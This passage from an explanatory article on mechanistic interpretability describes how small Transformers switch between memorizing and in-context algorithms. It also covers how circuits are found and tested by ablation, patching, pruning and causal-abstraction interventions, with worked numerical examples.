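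They then made memorization easier by giving the second MLP a learned vector that identified the true chain. The threshold rose about tenfold. This result is consistent with the competition, but it tests the effect of speed less cleanly. With the extra vector, the network doesn't have to infer the chain, so memorization is also more accurate from the start of each sequence. Some of the tenfold rise may come from this greater accuracy.

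A circuit that wins the early competition may not last. Above the first threshold, networks with intermediate K counted pairs for a while and then slowly began to recognise the training chains, because this reduced the training loss further. Their predictions on new chains got worse. A researcher who examined such a network at two points in training could therefore correctly identify two different algorithms.

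Gibson and colleagues estimate that this second change stops happening when K reaches about 7,000. They measured the interval between the appearance of the induction head and the point where the training loss fell below that of ideal pair counting. The interval grew approximately as

1 / (7,000 − K)²

If we ignore an offset in the fit, the interval with 4,000 chains would be four times the interval with 1,000. A separate estimate comes from the fraction of training chains that a network memorizes, which begins to fall at about 256 chains and would reach zero near 5,000 if it kept falling in a straight line. Both numbers are extrapolations and are hard to confirm directly, because a network that has not memorized its chains might just need more training.

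The falling fraction also means that a network may not treat all its training chains alike. With more than about 256 chains, it outperformed pair counting on some but not others. This may be because it recognises some chains and estimates the rest from context. However, the measurement compares only losses, so it does not identify the circuit used for each chain.

The second threshold probably reflects limited capacity. In a minimal version of the memorizing circuit, Gibson and colleagues found that a deeper encoder barely increased the number of chains the model could handle. Removing one hidden layer from the decoder reduced that number about tenfold, and a smaller task vector also reduced it. Telling the chains apart seems to be easier than retrieving the right transition probabilities once the chain is known.

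The minimal model could also learn to predict new chains if its training data was varied enough and its task vector had at least about 100 dimensions. Ten symbols form 100 ordered pairs, so a vector of that size can hold the frequency of every pair, and the decoder can read the relevant ones. The researchers found all four phases in the full network even when they forced its second attention layer to average evenly, as long as its vectors were wide enough. So this network could predict new chains without an induction head.

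### One mechanism for the first prediction, another for the next

A single input can also require more than one algorithm. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, interleaved segments from several linear dynamical systems in one sequence. Each segment began with one label and ended with another. When a system returned, it had the same labels and continued from the state where it had stopped. The researchers reassigned the labels for every sequence, so the network had to learn from the context which labels belonged to which system.

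Suppose the sequence is

red: 8, 4, 2; blue: 1, 3, 9; red: ?

Only the label "red" identifies the next number as 1, since blue would continue with 27. After the 1 appears, the label is no longer needed, because 1 is half of red's last value and not three times blue's. The halving rule must therefore apply, and the next number is 0.5. So a network could continue a system either by label-based recall, which retrieves the rule that goes with the label, or by observation-based recall, which finds the rule that explains the latest observation.

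The real systems were random 5 × 5 orthogonal matrices without noise. The network had 12 layers, eight heads per layer and 2.4 million parameters. In the main test, the network received ten observations from each of up to 19 systems, then the opening label of one of them and that system's next ten observations.

Training curves gave the first sign of separate mechanisms. The network got better at the second and later predictions after a label fairly early in training, but its first prediction stayed poor until it had processed more than 10 million training sequences, then improved sharply. This order is odd if the network always uses the label, because the label provides the same information for both. The number of systems in the context also affected the predictions differently. As it grew, the trained network's error on the first prediction stayed near 0.015, while its later predictions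 became less accurate. With more systems, more of them could plausibly explain an observation, even though a label still identifies just one.

Daniels and colleagues then changed the final label to that of another system in the context and left the observations unchanged. In the example, this means writing "blue" before 1, 0.5, and so on. The error on the first prediction rose at the point in training where it had previously fallen, as expected if the network predicts 27. The later predictions were nearly as accurate as with the correct label. So the network used the label for the first prediction, and the observations were enough for the rest.

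The next experiment made the first observation uninformative. In the example, the blue segment could be 1/27, 1/9, 1/3, so that both red and blue continue with 1. The number after that is 0.5 for red and 3 for blue, and the model can tell which is correct only from the label. The researchers set this up by choosing one common state and running each system backwards from it.

With two systems in the context, the squared error of the network's second prediction was then near 1, compared with about 0.01 in the ordinary test. Always answering zero would have given about the same error, because the average squared length of a state is 1. Averaging the two possible continuations would have given an error of roughly 0.5, so the network neither used the label nor combined the remaining possibilities well. Its predictions remained much worse than normal even after the second observation had revealed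 the right system. Daniels and colleagues therefore describe the observation-based mechanism as a suboptimal form of Bayesian prediction.

The first prediction stayed accurate in this experiment, but this is weak evidence for label-based recall, and the label swap is the better test. Every system led to the same next state, so retrieving the wrong system would also have produced the correct answer.

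Two further experiments show that a label can affect later predictions, even though the network fails to use it to choose between systems it has already seen. When the researchers put a familiar label before a new system, the second and later predictions were as good as with a correct new label. But when they put an unused label before the continuation of a familiar system, the second and third predictions became much worse late in training. The network seemed to treat the sequence partly as a new system and restart its estimate.

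To look for separate circuits, Daniels and colleagues used edge pruning, which searches for a small set of connections that can perform a task. From 32,936 connections, it selected 200 for the first prediction and 40 for the second. The two sets had no connections in common, and each performed poorly on the other's prediction:

| Network | Squared error, first prediction | Squared error, second prediction |
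|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| 200 connections | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| 40 connections | 0.32 | 0.02 |

This supports the conclusion from the label experiments, but it doesn't prove that the full network keeps the two computations completely separate. Each small circuit had five times the full network's error on its own prediction, so each is missing connections, which the two computations could share. The researchers also pruned a network from an earlier training run and used only one arrangement of five systems. They report a similar gap between first and second tokens in a language model's translations.

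### Circuits that replace one another

The label-based mechanism appeared after the observation-based one without replacing it. In *Beyond Induction Heads* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, later circuits replaced earlier ones. The networks had two attention layers and an MLP classifier, and learned three tasks, each of which labelled the same set of items differently. A prompt contained four labelled examples from one task, followed by an item that was not among them, so the network couldn't copy its label from the context. It had to identify the task and retrieve the label from its weights, much as the memorizing networks retrieve a transition table.

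With one head per layer, accuracy rose in three steps. It first levelled off at 30–40%, about what guessing among the new item's three possible labels would give, while both layers attended mainly to the new item. It rose to about 75% when the first layer began to attend to the labels in the examples. It reached 100% when the first layer switched to token binding, which pairs each item with its label, and the second layer attended to the positions holding these pairs.

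The middle phase may seem strange, because labels without their items say little about the task. Minegishi and colleagues explain the benefit in a simpler version with two tasks and no repeated labels. Suppose the new item's label is X in one task and Y in the other. If X appears among the examples, it belongs to a different item, so the answer must be Y. With K items and four examples, the incorrect candidate appears with probability 4/(K − 1). Guessing between the two candidates in all other cases gives an accuracy of

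1/2 + 2/(K − 1)

This is 79% for 8 items and 56% for 32. Networks restricted to the middle phase's attention pattern closely matched these values. Because these networks were restricted, the match shows what the pattern can achieve, but not that unrestricted networks use it in the same way.

In another test, Minegishi and colleagues gave an unrestricted network prompts with the labels shuffled among the examples, so the items no longer matched their labels but the set of labels stayed the same. Accuracy on these prompts also rose in the middle phase, as one would expect of a network that uses only the labels.

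The training data determined which phases appeared. With 128 or more items, networks went directly from the first phase to the last, probably because, according to the formula, the labels provide almost no benefit when K is large. Networks also skipped the first two phases when the researchers varied the items enough to make them hard to memorize. When one task was much more common than the others, the network memorized that task first, while the other tasks went directly to the circuit that uses whole examples. Accuracy averaged over all tasks hid most of this difference.

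A model can also change algorithms while its learning curve stays smooth. With two heads per layer, accuracy rose without clear steps, but measures of the heads' attention changed abruptly during training. One head developed a pattern like that of the first phase, and the other developed a pattern like that of the last. Most of this evidence comes from attention patterns, so it shows that the heads gather information from different places more clearly than it shows what each head contributes to the answer.

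### Data, checkpoint and position

A claim about what a stage of a network does therefore has to specify the training data and the checkpoint (the point in training the weights come from). For example, the claim that the second attention layer looks up earlier occurrences of the current symbol can be true of a network trained on 128 Markov chains soon after its induction head forms, but false after further training. With 32 chains, it may never be true.

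It also has to specify the position, since a network makes many predictions in one run. In the experiment with swapped labels, averaging the error over all ten predictions in the final segment would reduce the label's effect on the first prediction to a tenth of its size. A researcher who saw only the average might conclude that the label hardly matters, although the first prediction depends on it.

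## How is the circuit behind a prediction found?

Reading the weights of a small Transformer isn't enough to show which computations a prediction depends on, so researchers draw the network as a graph, remove connections and measure how much the prediction changes. The circuit consists of the connections they cannot remove without substantially changing the prediction. The result depends on the order in which they remove connections and on what they substitute for the missing signals, so two careful searches of the same network can produce different circuits.

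### Twenty-three connections

In a two-layer network with one attention block and one MLP per layer, followed by a linear readout, every block adds its output to the residual stream. The input to each block is therefore a sum, with one term for the token vector and one for each earlier block. Each term is a connection in the graph. An attention block uses this sum three times, to compute its queries, keys and values, so it has three connections from each source.

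| Reader | Sources | Connections |
|---|---|---|
| First attention block | token vector | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| First MLP | token vector, first attention block | 2 |
| Second attention block | token vector and both first-layer blocks | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Second MLP | token vector and three earlier blocks | 4 |
| Readout | token vector and all four blocks | 5 |

That makes 23 connections. Any subset could be the circuit, so there are 2²³, or about 8.4 million, candidates. At a hundredth of a second each, testing them all would take about a day.

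Gibson and colleagues also have 23 connections in their graph, but they divide the second attention block differently. Its output is a weighted average of values, so they split it into three parts, which come from the token vectors, the first attention block and the first MLP. They count these parts as separate sources for the second MLP and the readout, and leave out the value inputs. This lets them remove, for example, only what the second attention block has collected from the first MLP. (They keep the scale of each block's normalisation fixed, because otherwise removing one part would rescale the others.)

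A connection in this graph covers all positions at once. A circuit can therefore include the connection from the first attention block to the second block's keys without specifying which positions the information moves between. Those positions have to be identified from the attention patterns.

The graph grows quickly with the size of the network. GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, counts roughly 32,000 connections between its components. The number of subsets of these connections has more than 9,600 digits, so any search can test only a tiny fraction of them.

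### Removing one connection at a time

Gibson and colleagues started with the simplest search. They ran the network on 512 sequences and stored the vector that each connection carried. Then, for each connection, they ran the network on the same sequences again and replaced that connection's vector with its average over the batch. The average is the same for every sequence, so the connection no longer gives the receiving block any information about the particular sequence.

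They measured the damage with the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. If p is the original distribution over next symbols and q is the distribution after the replacement, the divergence is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(s) · log [p(s) / q(s)]

where the sum runs over the symbols s. It is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it is large if q gives a low probability to symbols that are likely under p.

After A B A C A B A, for example, a network that counts pairs gives A, B and C probabilities of 0, 2/3 and 1/3. Suppose that removing one connection stops the second attention block from matching symbols, so it attends evenly to the whole sequence. The probabilities then become 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The original probabilities of B and C are both 7/3 times the new ones, so the divergence is log(7/3), or about 0.85. Swapping p and q would make the divergence infinite, because the original probability of A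 is zero.

Gibson and colleagues averaged the divergence over positions and sequences, normalised the scores, and kept every connection that scored above 0.25. They then tested each provisional circuit by removing all other connections at once, and tried adding or removing single connections.

This second step corrected some of the scores from the first. In the circuit that counts pairs, the connection from the first MLP to the second had passed the threshold but was unnecessary. Another, which carries information from the first MLP through the second attention block straight to the readout, had fallen below the threshold but clearly improved the circuit. The same information also reaches the readout through the second MLP, which may be why removing this connection from the intact network did little harm.

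### When either of two connections is enough

Suppose two connections carry the signals a and b, which are both 1 when the next symbol should be B. A later component adds them up but limits the total to 1, so its output is

min(1, a + b)

If we replace only a or only b with 0, the output is still 1. Both connections therefore score zero, and a search that removes one connection at a time discards both. But when both signals are 0, the output is 0, and the network no longer predicts B.

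Running the circuit alone, as Gibson and colleagues did, would show that something is missing, but not what. One could also test the connections in pairs. The small network's 23 connections form only 253 pairs, but the 32,000 connections of GPT-2 small form about 512 million, and this test would still miss a signal with three copies.

The opposite case, where the output is a × b, is easier. Removing either signal reduces the output from 1 to 0, so single ablations find both connections.

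### Patching a component or a single path

In activation patching, the replacement comes from a different input instead of an average. Researchers usually pair a clean input that produces the behaviour, such as A B A B A, with a corrupted one that doesn't, such as A C A C A. They insert the signal from the corrupted run into the clean run and measure the change in a score, such as the log-probability of B minus that of C.

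Patching a whole component changes what every later block receives from it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, describe a more precise version called path patching, which changes only what one chosen component receives from another.

Path patching can therefore test whether the component named in a stage claim uses the earlier stage's result. In the sequence 8, 4, 2, for example, patching the pair (8, 4) only in what the second-layer head collects for the last position would show whether the network uses that pair there to predict 1. The disadvantage is that the number of paths grows quickly. A signal that can pass through any combination of ten intermediate blocks has 1,024 possible routes from its source to the output.

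### Searching a large graph

ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies path patching to one connection at a time, working backwards from the output. It replaces each connection's signal with the one from the corrupted input and measures the effect on the score. If the effect is below a threshold, ACDC removes the connection permanently. Otherwise it keeps the connection and moves on to those that feed into it.

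Because removals are permanent, ACDC finds only one of the two redundant connections. If it tests a first, the output stays at 1, so it removes a. Removing b then reduces the output to 0, so it keeps b. If it tests b first, it keeps a instead. Barez and colleagues list this dependence on test order among the method's weaknesses, along with the choice of threshold. Many removals that each do little harm can also do a lot of harm together. ACDC also needs a separate run for each connection it tests, up to 32,000 runs for GPT-2 small.

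Edge attribution patching avoids these runs by estimating the effect of each patch from a gradient:

effect ≈ (slope of the score with respect to the signal) × (clean signal − corrupted signal)

When the signals are vectors, the product is a dot product. Running the model once on the clean input and once on the corrupted input gives all the signals. One backward pass, the calculation used to obtain gradients in training, gives all the slopes. The amount of computation therefore hardly depends on the number of connections.

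The estimate is exact if the score changes in a straight line between the two signals. If it doesn't, the slope at the clean input can be misleading. In the example, a + b is 2 and the limit is 1, so a small change to either signal has no effect. Both slopes are zero, and the method misses both connections, as single ablations do.

A variant uses integrated gradients, which average the slope over several points between the corrupted and the clean input. As a and b rise together from 0 to 1, the slope for each is 1 until their total reaches the limit, when both are 0.5, and 0 after that. The average slope is 0.5, so each connection gets a score of 0.5 and the method keeps both. The variant needs more backward passes, but far fewer than one per connection.

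A further approach treats the search as an optimisation problem. Edge pruning, which Daniels and colleagues used to compare the circuits for the first and second predictions after a label, gives each connection a mask between 0 and 1. A mask of 1 lets the normal signal through, and a mask of 0 replaces it. The network's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts all the masks together to minimise

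prediction error + penalty × number of connections kept

In the two-connection example, the optimal solution keeps only one connection, and the random starting values of the masks may determine which one. According to Barez and colleagues, learned masks usually give smaller circuits than the other methods, but the results can depend on chance and on settings such as the learning rate.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, learned masks on individual neurons and channels (single entries of internal vectors) instead of connections. Each mask is either on or off, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent can't use it to learn. They used the slope of a smooth curve instead. At every level of accuracy they tried, their circuits were much smaller than those they got by ranking the same components by gradient. But the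 search took a lot of computation, because they tuned its settings separately for every combination of model and task, with 256 pruning runs for each. The early runs generally gave poor results.

| Method | Cost | Keeps in the two-connection example |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablations | one run per connection | neither |
| ACDC | up to one run per connection | the one tested last |
| Edge attribution patching | two forward runs, one backward pass | neither |
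| With integrated gradients | several backward passes | both |
| Learned masks | a training run, often many | one, partly by chance |

### What should replace a missing signal?

The replacement value can matter as much as the search method. Suppose a connection carries a signal of either 4 or 6, equally often, and the output is the sum of this signal and others. The signal averages 5, and only the deviation of 1 above or below this depends on the sequence. The table shows how much each kind of replacement changes the output.

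| Replacement | Average squared change |
|---|---|
| Zero | (16 + 36)/2 = 26 |
| Mean | 1 |
| Value from a random other sequence | (0 + 4)/2 = 2 |

A search that keeps every connection with an effect above 1.5 would include this one in the circuit under zero and resampled replacement, but not under mean replacement.

Most of the effect of replacing the value with zero comes from removing the constant 5, which contains no information about the sequence. Even a connection that always carried 5 would score 25. Gao and colleagues found a similar case in a network that closes quotation marks in Python code. One head's query seemed to be the same for every input. Fixing it at a constant raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, while setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147. The head needs a non-zero query, but it hardly matters whether the query varies with the input.

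Mean replacement removes the information and leaves the constant. But the mean may be a value that never occurs, like 5 in the example, and later nonlinear components may respond to it unpredictably. Gao and colleagues argue that this will usually make a circuit look worse than it is, because an unnatural value is more likely to harm performance than to improve it. That is plausible as a general rule, but a circuit could still sometimes look better than it is.

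Resampling uses only natural values, but it replaces the original information with false information rather than just removing it. In the example, this doubles the squared change, and the same factor of two holds for any signal that is simply added to the output. A circuit therefore has to include more connections to reach the same accuracy. This is consistent with early results by Gao and colleagues, in which circuits had much more difficulty passing a test that used values drawn from all the training data than one that used means.

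A less obvious weakness of patching between matched inputs is that it can miss a connection that carries the same information in both. In A B A B A and A C A C A, the last symbol is A both times. An induction head needs that A to find the right matches, but patching it from one sequence into the other changes nothing, so the connection that carries it to the head's query appears unimportant. Averaging over sequences that end in different symbols would reveal its role.

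Gao and colleagues met this problem in a task where the network has to remember whether a Python variable is a set or a string. The prompts in each pair used the same variable name and differed only in the variable's type, so activation patching missed the part of the circuit that copies the name to the final position. They got good scores much more easily with patching than with mean ablation, but the circuits they found with patching were less complete.

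Using a mean doesn't solve the problem alone, because it also depends on the data. If every sequence in the batch ended in A, the batch average would also preserve the A. Gao and colleagues averaged over the general training data rather than the prompts for one task, so their averages removed information common to the whole task.

### Scoring a circuit

To compare circuits, researchers need a measure of how well each one reproduces the full network. Khadka uses the score

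faithfulness = 1 − D / D(empty)

where D is the KL divergence between the predictions of the full network and the circuit, and D(empty) is the divergence when every connection is cut. A perfect match scores 1, and the empty circuit scores 0.

Suppose a circuit predicts 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 for A, B and C, while the full network predicts 0, 2/3 and 1/3. The divergence between them is about 0.105. If the empty circuit gives each symbol 1/3, its divergence is 0.462 and the circuit scores 0.77. If the empty circuit instead predicts the symbol frequencies 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, its divergence is 0.847 and the circuit scores 0.88. The empty circuit's predictions depend on the replacement values, so faithfulness scores from studies that use different replacements are not directly comparable.

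Other studies measure the fraction of the score difference between a corrupted and a clean run that a circuit restores. If the score is −2 on the corrupted input and 2 on the clean one, a circuit that reaches 1 has restored three quarters of the difference. Barez and colleagues point out that this fraction can exceed 1 or fall below 0, and that it becomes unstable when the two runs have similar scores.

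A faithful circuit may still be incomplete. In the example with two redundant connections, a circuit with only one of them reproduces the output exactly, so its faithfulness is 1. But if we remove that circuit from the full network, the network still makes the same prediction through the other connection. Removing the circuit therefore reveals an omission that the faithfulness score doesn't. Barez and colleagues list some measures of completeness that would also miss this omission, such as the share of the original performance that a simplified version of the network recovers. They also report that circuits are rarely small, sufficient and necessary at once, and typically explain 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour.

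Scores like these can also be used to train a network to search for circuits. Khadka's program, MechRL, learns a policy for removing connections from GPT-2 small. It receives a reward for each connection it removes, but a heavy penalty if faithfulness falls below a target. After training on twelve tasks, the same policy found circuits for seven others without further training. On a simple logic task, for example, its circuit had 1,175 connections and a faithfulness of 0.83. Brief further training reduced the circuit to 290 connections and raised its faithfulness to 0.92.

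Khadka does not claim that MechRL improves on the older methods, which search separately for each task and still find smaller circuits with less computation. MechRL's contribution is that one search helps with the next. It also depends on a gradient method, because its policy can choose only among the 3,000 connections with the highest integrated-gradient scores. With all 3,000 in place, faithfulness was 0.93 to 0.99 on four versions of a task about people's names, but only 0.85 to 0.92 on four versions of a task about documenting Python functions. Ranking connections by gradient can therefore discard some that matter, even when it keeps almost a tenth of the graph.

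Most of these methods average their scores over many inputs, which can hide a mechanism that operates on only a few. Barez and colleagues describe a 2026 extension of the integrated-gradient method that searches for a separate circuit for each prompt. They present it as a way to find small, faithful circuits when the relevant computation varies between inputs, as it may in ordinary language.

### Networks trained to have small circuits

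In an ordinary Transformer, nearly every weight is non-zero, so each neuron receives input from every channel of the residual stream. A circuit traced through individual neurons and channels can therefore be too large to understand, even with a good search method. To address this, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained Transformers in which most weights are exactly zero, so each neuron is connected to only a few channels.

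After each update, the training method sets all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. The network starts with all its weights, and the fraction it may keep usually falls gradually over the first half of training. A zeroed weight can return if a later update makes it large enough. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in a thousand is non-zero. The method also keeps only the largest quarter of activations at each location.

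The researchers trained these networks on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that reached a given loss. These circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits for the same tasks in an ordinary network with the same loss on general Python code. Removing a circuit from the full sparse network severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits also passed the removal test.

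The circuit for closing strings has two stages and only nine connections, each a single weight. At the opening quotation mark, the first MLP computes two numbers. One is positive for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first number as its key to find the opening mark, and the second as its value to copy the type of mark to the end of the string.

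Another circuit, which tracks the type of a variable called "current", resembles token binding. An early head copies the variable's name to the position of the value assigned to it, such as an empty set. When the name appears again, a later head attends to the position that holds the copied name and retrieves the type from there. Gao and colleagues are less certain about this circuit, which they could not fully separate into parts with a clear meaning.

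A third circuit determines whether to close one or two levels of nested lists. One head averages a signal for opening brackets over the context, and a later head compares the average with a threshold. If this account is right, the network should make mistakes on long lists, where the same number of brackets gives a smaller average. The full network failed on long nested lists, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability. This failure supports the account more strongly than a good score on the original task would, because the researchers predicted it from the circuit before testing for it.

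The same circuit contained real redundancy. Two successive attention layers wrote almost the same signal to one channel, and the second apparently amplified the first. Replacing the second layer's contribution with a multiple of the first's (plus a constant) raised the loss by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 for setting it to zero. The researchers therefore removed the second contribution and enlarged the first to compensate. They warn that rescaling without first checking that the signals are redundant can hide separate functions.

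Sparse training takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training for the same ability, and Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep circuits understandable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. A sparse network might also learn a different algorithm from an ordinary one. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained sparse networks alongside an existing ordinary network, with learned translations between their activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary network became much more likely to choose the other mark. A second test, on a different task, had a weaker effect, and they describe both results as preliminary.

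Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that even their best circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces activations with others that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. If a signal supposedly matters only because it is high or low, replacing one high value with another should make no difference. This held for some tasks but not for others, such as the list task, where one signal in the circuit has three meaningful levels, for positions outside a list, inside one list and inside two. Causal scrubbing also requires the circuit to work when components outside it take any value that occurs in the training data, but they had tested their circuits only with those components set to their mean values.

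## How is a proposed stage tested by intervention?

Finding a circuit shows which parts of a network a prediction depends on, but not what those parts compute. Suppose a search for the circuit that continues the sequence 8, 4, 2 finds one head in the first layer, one head in the second, and the readout. The first head copies each number one place to the right. The second compares the current number with the stored inputs and collects the stored targets. With linear attention, this circuit can take a gradient step towards the multiplier. With a sharp softmax that favours close matches, it finds the past input nearest to 2, which is 4, and copies the number that followed it. Both algorithms use the same connections, so cutting any of them would harm both.

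To tell such algorithms apart, researchers change what a signal contains instead of removing it. They then check whether the output changes as the proposed algorithm predicts.

### The same change in the algorithm and the network

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, turned this idea into a general theory. The researcher writes the proposed algorithm as a set of variables, each with a rule for computing it from the others. An alignment then assigns each variable a group of activations in the network and a way of translating them into the variable's values. Under the hypothesis, any remaining activations are irrelevant.

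Their main example is a task with two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables:

Y₁ = whether the first two shapes are the same

Y₂ = whether the last two shapes are the same

answer = whether Y₁ and Y₂ are equal

In this example, the base input is triangle, triangle, triangle, square. Y₁ is true and Y₂ is false, so the answer is false. The source input is square, triangle, triangle, triangle, for which Y₁ is false. An interchange intervention sets Y₁ in the base run to its value in the source run. Both variables are then false, so the algorithm's answer becomes true.

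The researcher runs the network on the source input, records the activations assigned to Y₁, inserts them into the base run, and lets the later layers compute the rest. If the network implements the algorithm under this alignment, it should also answer "true". The correct answer to both original inputs is "false", so the network can't pass by repeating its answer to either one.

Geiger and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand to implement this algorithm, then confirmed that the network and the algorithm agreed under every possible swap. With three shapes there are 81 inputs, which gives 6,561 ways to choose a base and a source, and 531,441 ways to choose a base and a separate source for each variable.

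A researcher can label activations without knowing beforehand which ones mean "true", by running the algorithm on the same input and using the value it computes as the label. This restricts the test to activations that some input produces. It can also rule out an alignment, because if two inputs produce identical activations but the algorithm computes different values of the variable for them, those activations can't hold the variable. For example, if the vector at the second position contained only the ratio of the second number to the first, it would be the same for the sequences 8, 4 and 6, 3, so it could not contain the pair.

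### Scoring the swaps

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly. Interchange intervention accuracy measures how close they come:

accuracy = (swaps after which both give the same output) / (swaps tested)

If the base and source are always the same input, no swap changes anything, and the score only measures how often the network and the algorithm give the same answer on ordinary inputs. Swaps between different inputs can be uninformative too. If the shapes are random, a pair matches with probability 1/3, so Y₁ has the same value in base and source with probability (1/3)² + (2/3)² = 5/9. If the network solves the task but the researcher has assigned Y₁ to activations that it never uses, its answer stays the same after every swap. This incorrect alignment would still score about 56%, because the answer should change in only four of nine cases. It would score 0% if the researcher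 counted only the swaps that should change the answer.

The score therefore depends on which swaps the researcher samples. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats the score as an average over a stated distribution of inputs and interventions, and notes that changing the distribution changes the claim. For example, swapping each variable with probability 0.1 is a much milder test than swapping each with probability 0.5.

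The score also has sampling error. With 1,000 random swaps, the simplest bound Asiaee uses gives a 95% margin of about 4.3 percentage points either way, and reducing this to one point takes more than 18,000 swaps. These figures hold only if the researcher fixes the number of swaps in advance. A researcher who watches the score and stops when it looks good needs a wider margin, about 9.5 points after 1,000 swaps with the simplest method. Asiaee also describes a method that adapts to the variance of the results, which cut the number of tests needed by a factor of 10 to 30 in experiments.

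Exact agreement is too strict for numerical predictions, so a researcher would count how often the network's output falls within some tolerance of the algorithm's, or report the average distance between the two. Geiger and colleagues' definition of approximate abstraction allows either. A high score is evidence about one particular alignment. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) notes that an algorithm is a faithful interpretation of a network only relative to the alignment between them.

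### Swapping one stored pair

For the base sequence 8, 4, 2, a two-stage hypothesis has one variable for each stored pair, 8→4 and 4→2. To test it, we can run the model on a source sequence, 8, 16, 32. If the hypothesis is right, the vector at the second position after the first layer holds the pair 8→16. Inserting that vector at the same point in the base run should then give an internal dataset of 8→16 and 4→2.

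The swap has to come after the first layer. By then the last position has already copied the 4, so its own pair, 4→2, stays intact. Changing the input from 8, 4, 2 to 8, 16, 2 instead would alter both pairs, giving 8→16 and 16→2.

Least squares on the edited pairs gives a multiplier of (8·16 + 4·2) / (8² + 4²) = 136/80 = 1.7, so the prediction should rise from 1 to 3.4. Other methods respond differently:

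| Method | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1 | 3.4 |
| One gradient step from zero (step size 0.01) | 0.8 | 2.72 |
| Average of the ratios | 1 | 2.5 |
| Ratio of the latest pair only | 1 | 1 |
| Copy the successor of the nearest past input | 2 | 2 |

Three of these methods predict 1 before the swap, so the original sequence can't distinguish them. After it, all three give different answers.

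A single result could still be a coincidence. A network that averages the stored targets, with a weight of 0.1 on the first pair and 0.9 on the second, would also predict 3.4 after the swap, because 0.1 × 16 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.4. But it would have predicted 2.2 before the swap, where least squares predicts 1. Trying several targets would also distinguish the two methods. If the first pair is 8→y, least squares predicts 0.2y + 0.2, so adding 1 to y should raise the prediction by 0.2. The weighted average would rise by only 0.1.

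These numbers are illustrative, not experimental results. Von Oswald and colleagues, whose networks provide the main evidence for a fitting stage, did not swap stored pairs. Gibson and colleagues' task-vector patch replaced a summary of the whole sequence, not one entry in a dataset.

In a closer published case, Gao and colleagues changed the stored type of a quotation mark, and the output changed to match. But this circuit only has to look up one stored item, so the experiment can't show how a network would combine several items into a fit.

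### Finding the activations to swap

Inserting the whole vector at the second position tests whether something there affects the prediction in the right way. To test whether the network stores an input and a target separately, a researcher would have to swap one without the other. Let the source now be 4, 16, 64, whose second position holds 4→16. Three swaps into 8, 4, 2 are possible, and least squares gives a different prediction for each:

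| Part swapped | Resulting pair | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Input and target | 4→16 | 4.5 |
| Target only | 8→16 | 3.4 |
| Input only | 4→4 | 1.5 |

The difficulty is that the target may have no neurons of its own. Suppose two neurons hold the pair in mixed form:

first neuron = 0.6 × input − 0.8 × target

second neuron = 0.8 × input + 0.6 × target

The neurons have values 1.6 and 8.8 for 8→4, and −10.4 and 12.8 for 4→16. Swapping only the first neuron gives −10.4 and 8.8, which corresponds to an input of 0.8 and a target of 13.6, numbers that appear in neither sequence. Least squares would then predict about 2.3, which matches none of the three swaps in the table, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't store the pair.

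The target is still encoded along a direction that combines both neurons, since −0.8 × (first neuron) + 0.6 × (second neuron) recovers it exactly. Changing the vector only along this direction gives neuron values of −8 and 16, which encode the pair 8→16.

Distributed alignment search learns such directions. In the general case, the swap is

new vector = base + P · (source − base)

where P is the projection onto a chosen subspace. It takes the component inside the subspace from the source and leaves the rest of the base vector alone. The search starts with an arbitrary subspace and many pairs of base and source inputs. For each pair, the algorithm gives the output that should follow the swap. Gradient descent then rotates the subspace to bring the network's outputs closer to these, while the network's own weights stay fixed. The final score should come from pairs of inputs that the search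 did not use, since the search has optimised the subspace for the others.

In earlier work on causal abstraction, researchers had to guess the alignment. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* calls this a clear limitation, because testing the wrong alignments might miss causal structure. Geiger and colleagues also trained a network on the shapes task instead of setting its weights by hand. They could not tell from its weights whether it used the two-variable algorithm, but distributed alignment search found a rotation under which the algorithm held.

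The researcher still has to choose the algorithm, the layer, the position and the number of dimensions to swap. A failed search may mean that one of these is wrong, or that the network encodes the variable in a way no rotation can isolate. Geiger and colleagues allow for nonlinear encodings for this reason. A successful search can also mislead, because it may find a subspace that affects the output but the network does not normally use.

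The algorithm must also use only variables that the network could hold. The one-layer construction with linear attention never computes the multiplier, so an algorithm with the multiplier as a variable would have no valid alignment. A version that computes the prediction directly from the stored pairs could pass every test.

### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention usually tests one or two variables at a time and doesn't directly test the claim that everything else is irrelevant. *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan and colleagues, Redwood Research, 2022) tests a whole hypothesis at once. It replaces every activation that could be replaced under the hypothesis, and if the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before.

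Take the statistical induction head on A B A C A B A. A simple hypothesis is that the second-layer head's key at each position depends only on the stored predecessor, its value only on the symbol at that position, and its query only on the final symbol. The test then goes as follows:

1. Pick a reference sequence at random from the data, here A B A C A B A, and note which symbol really came next.
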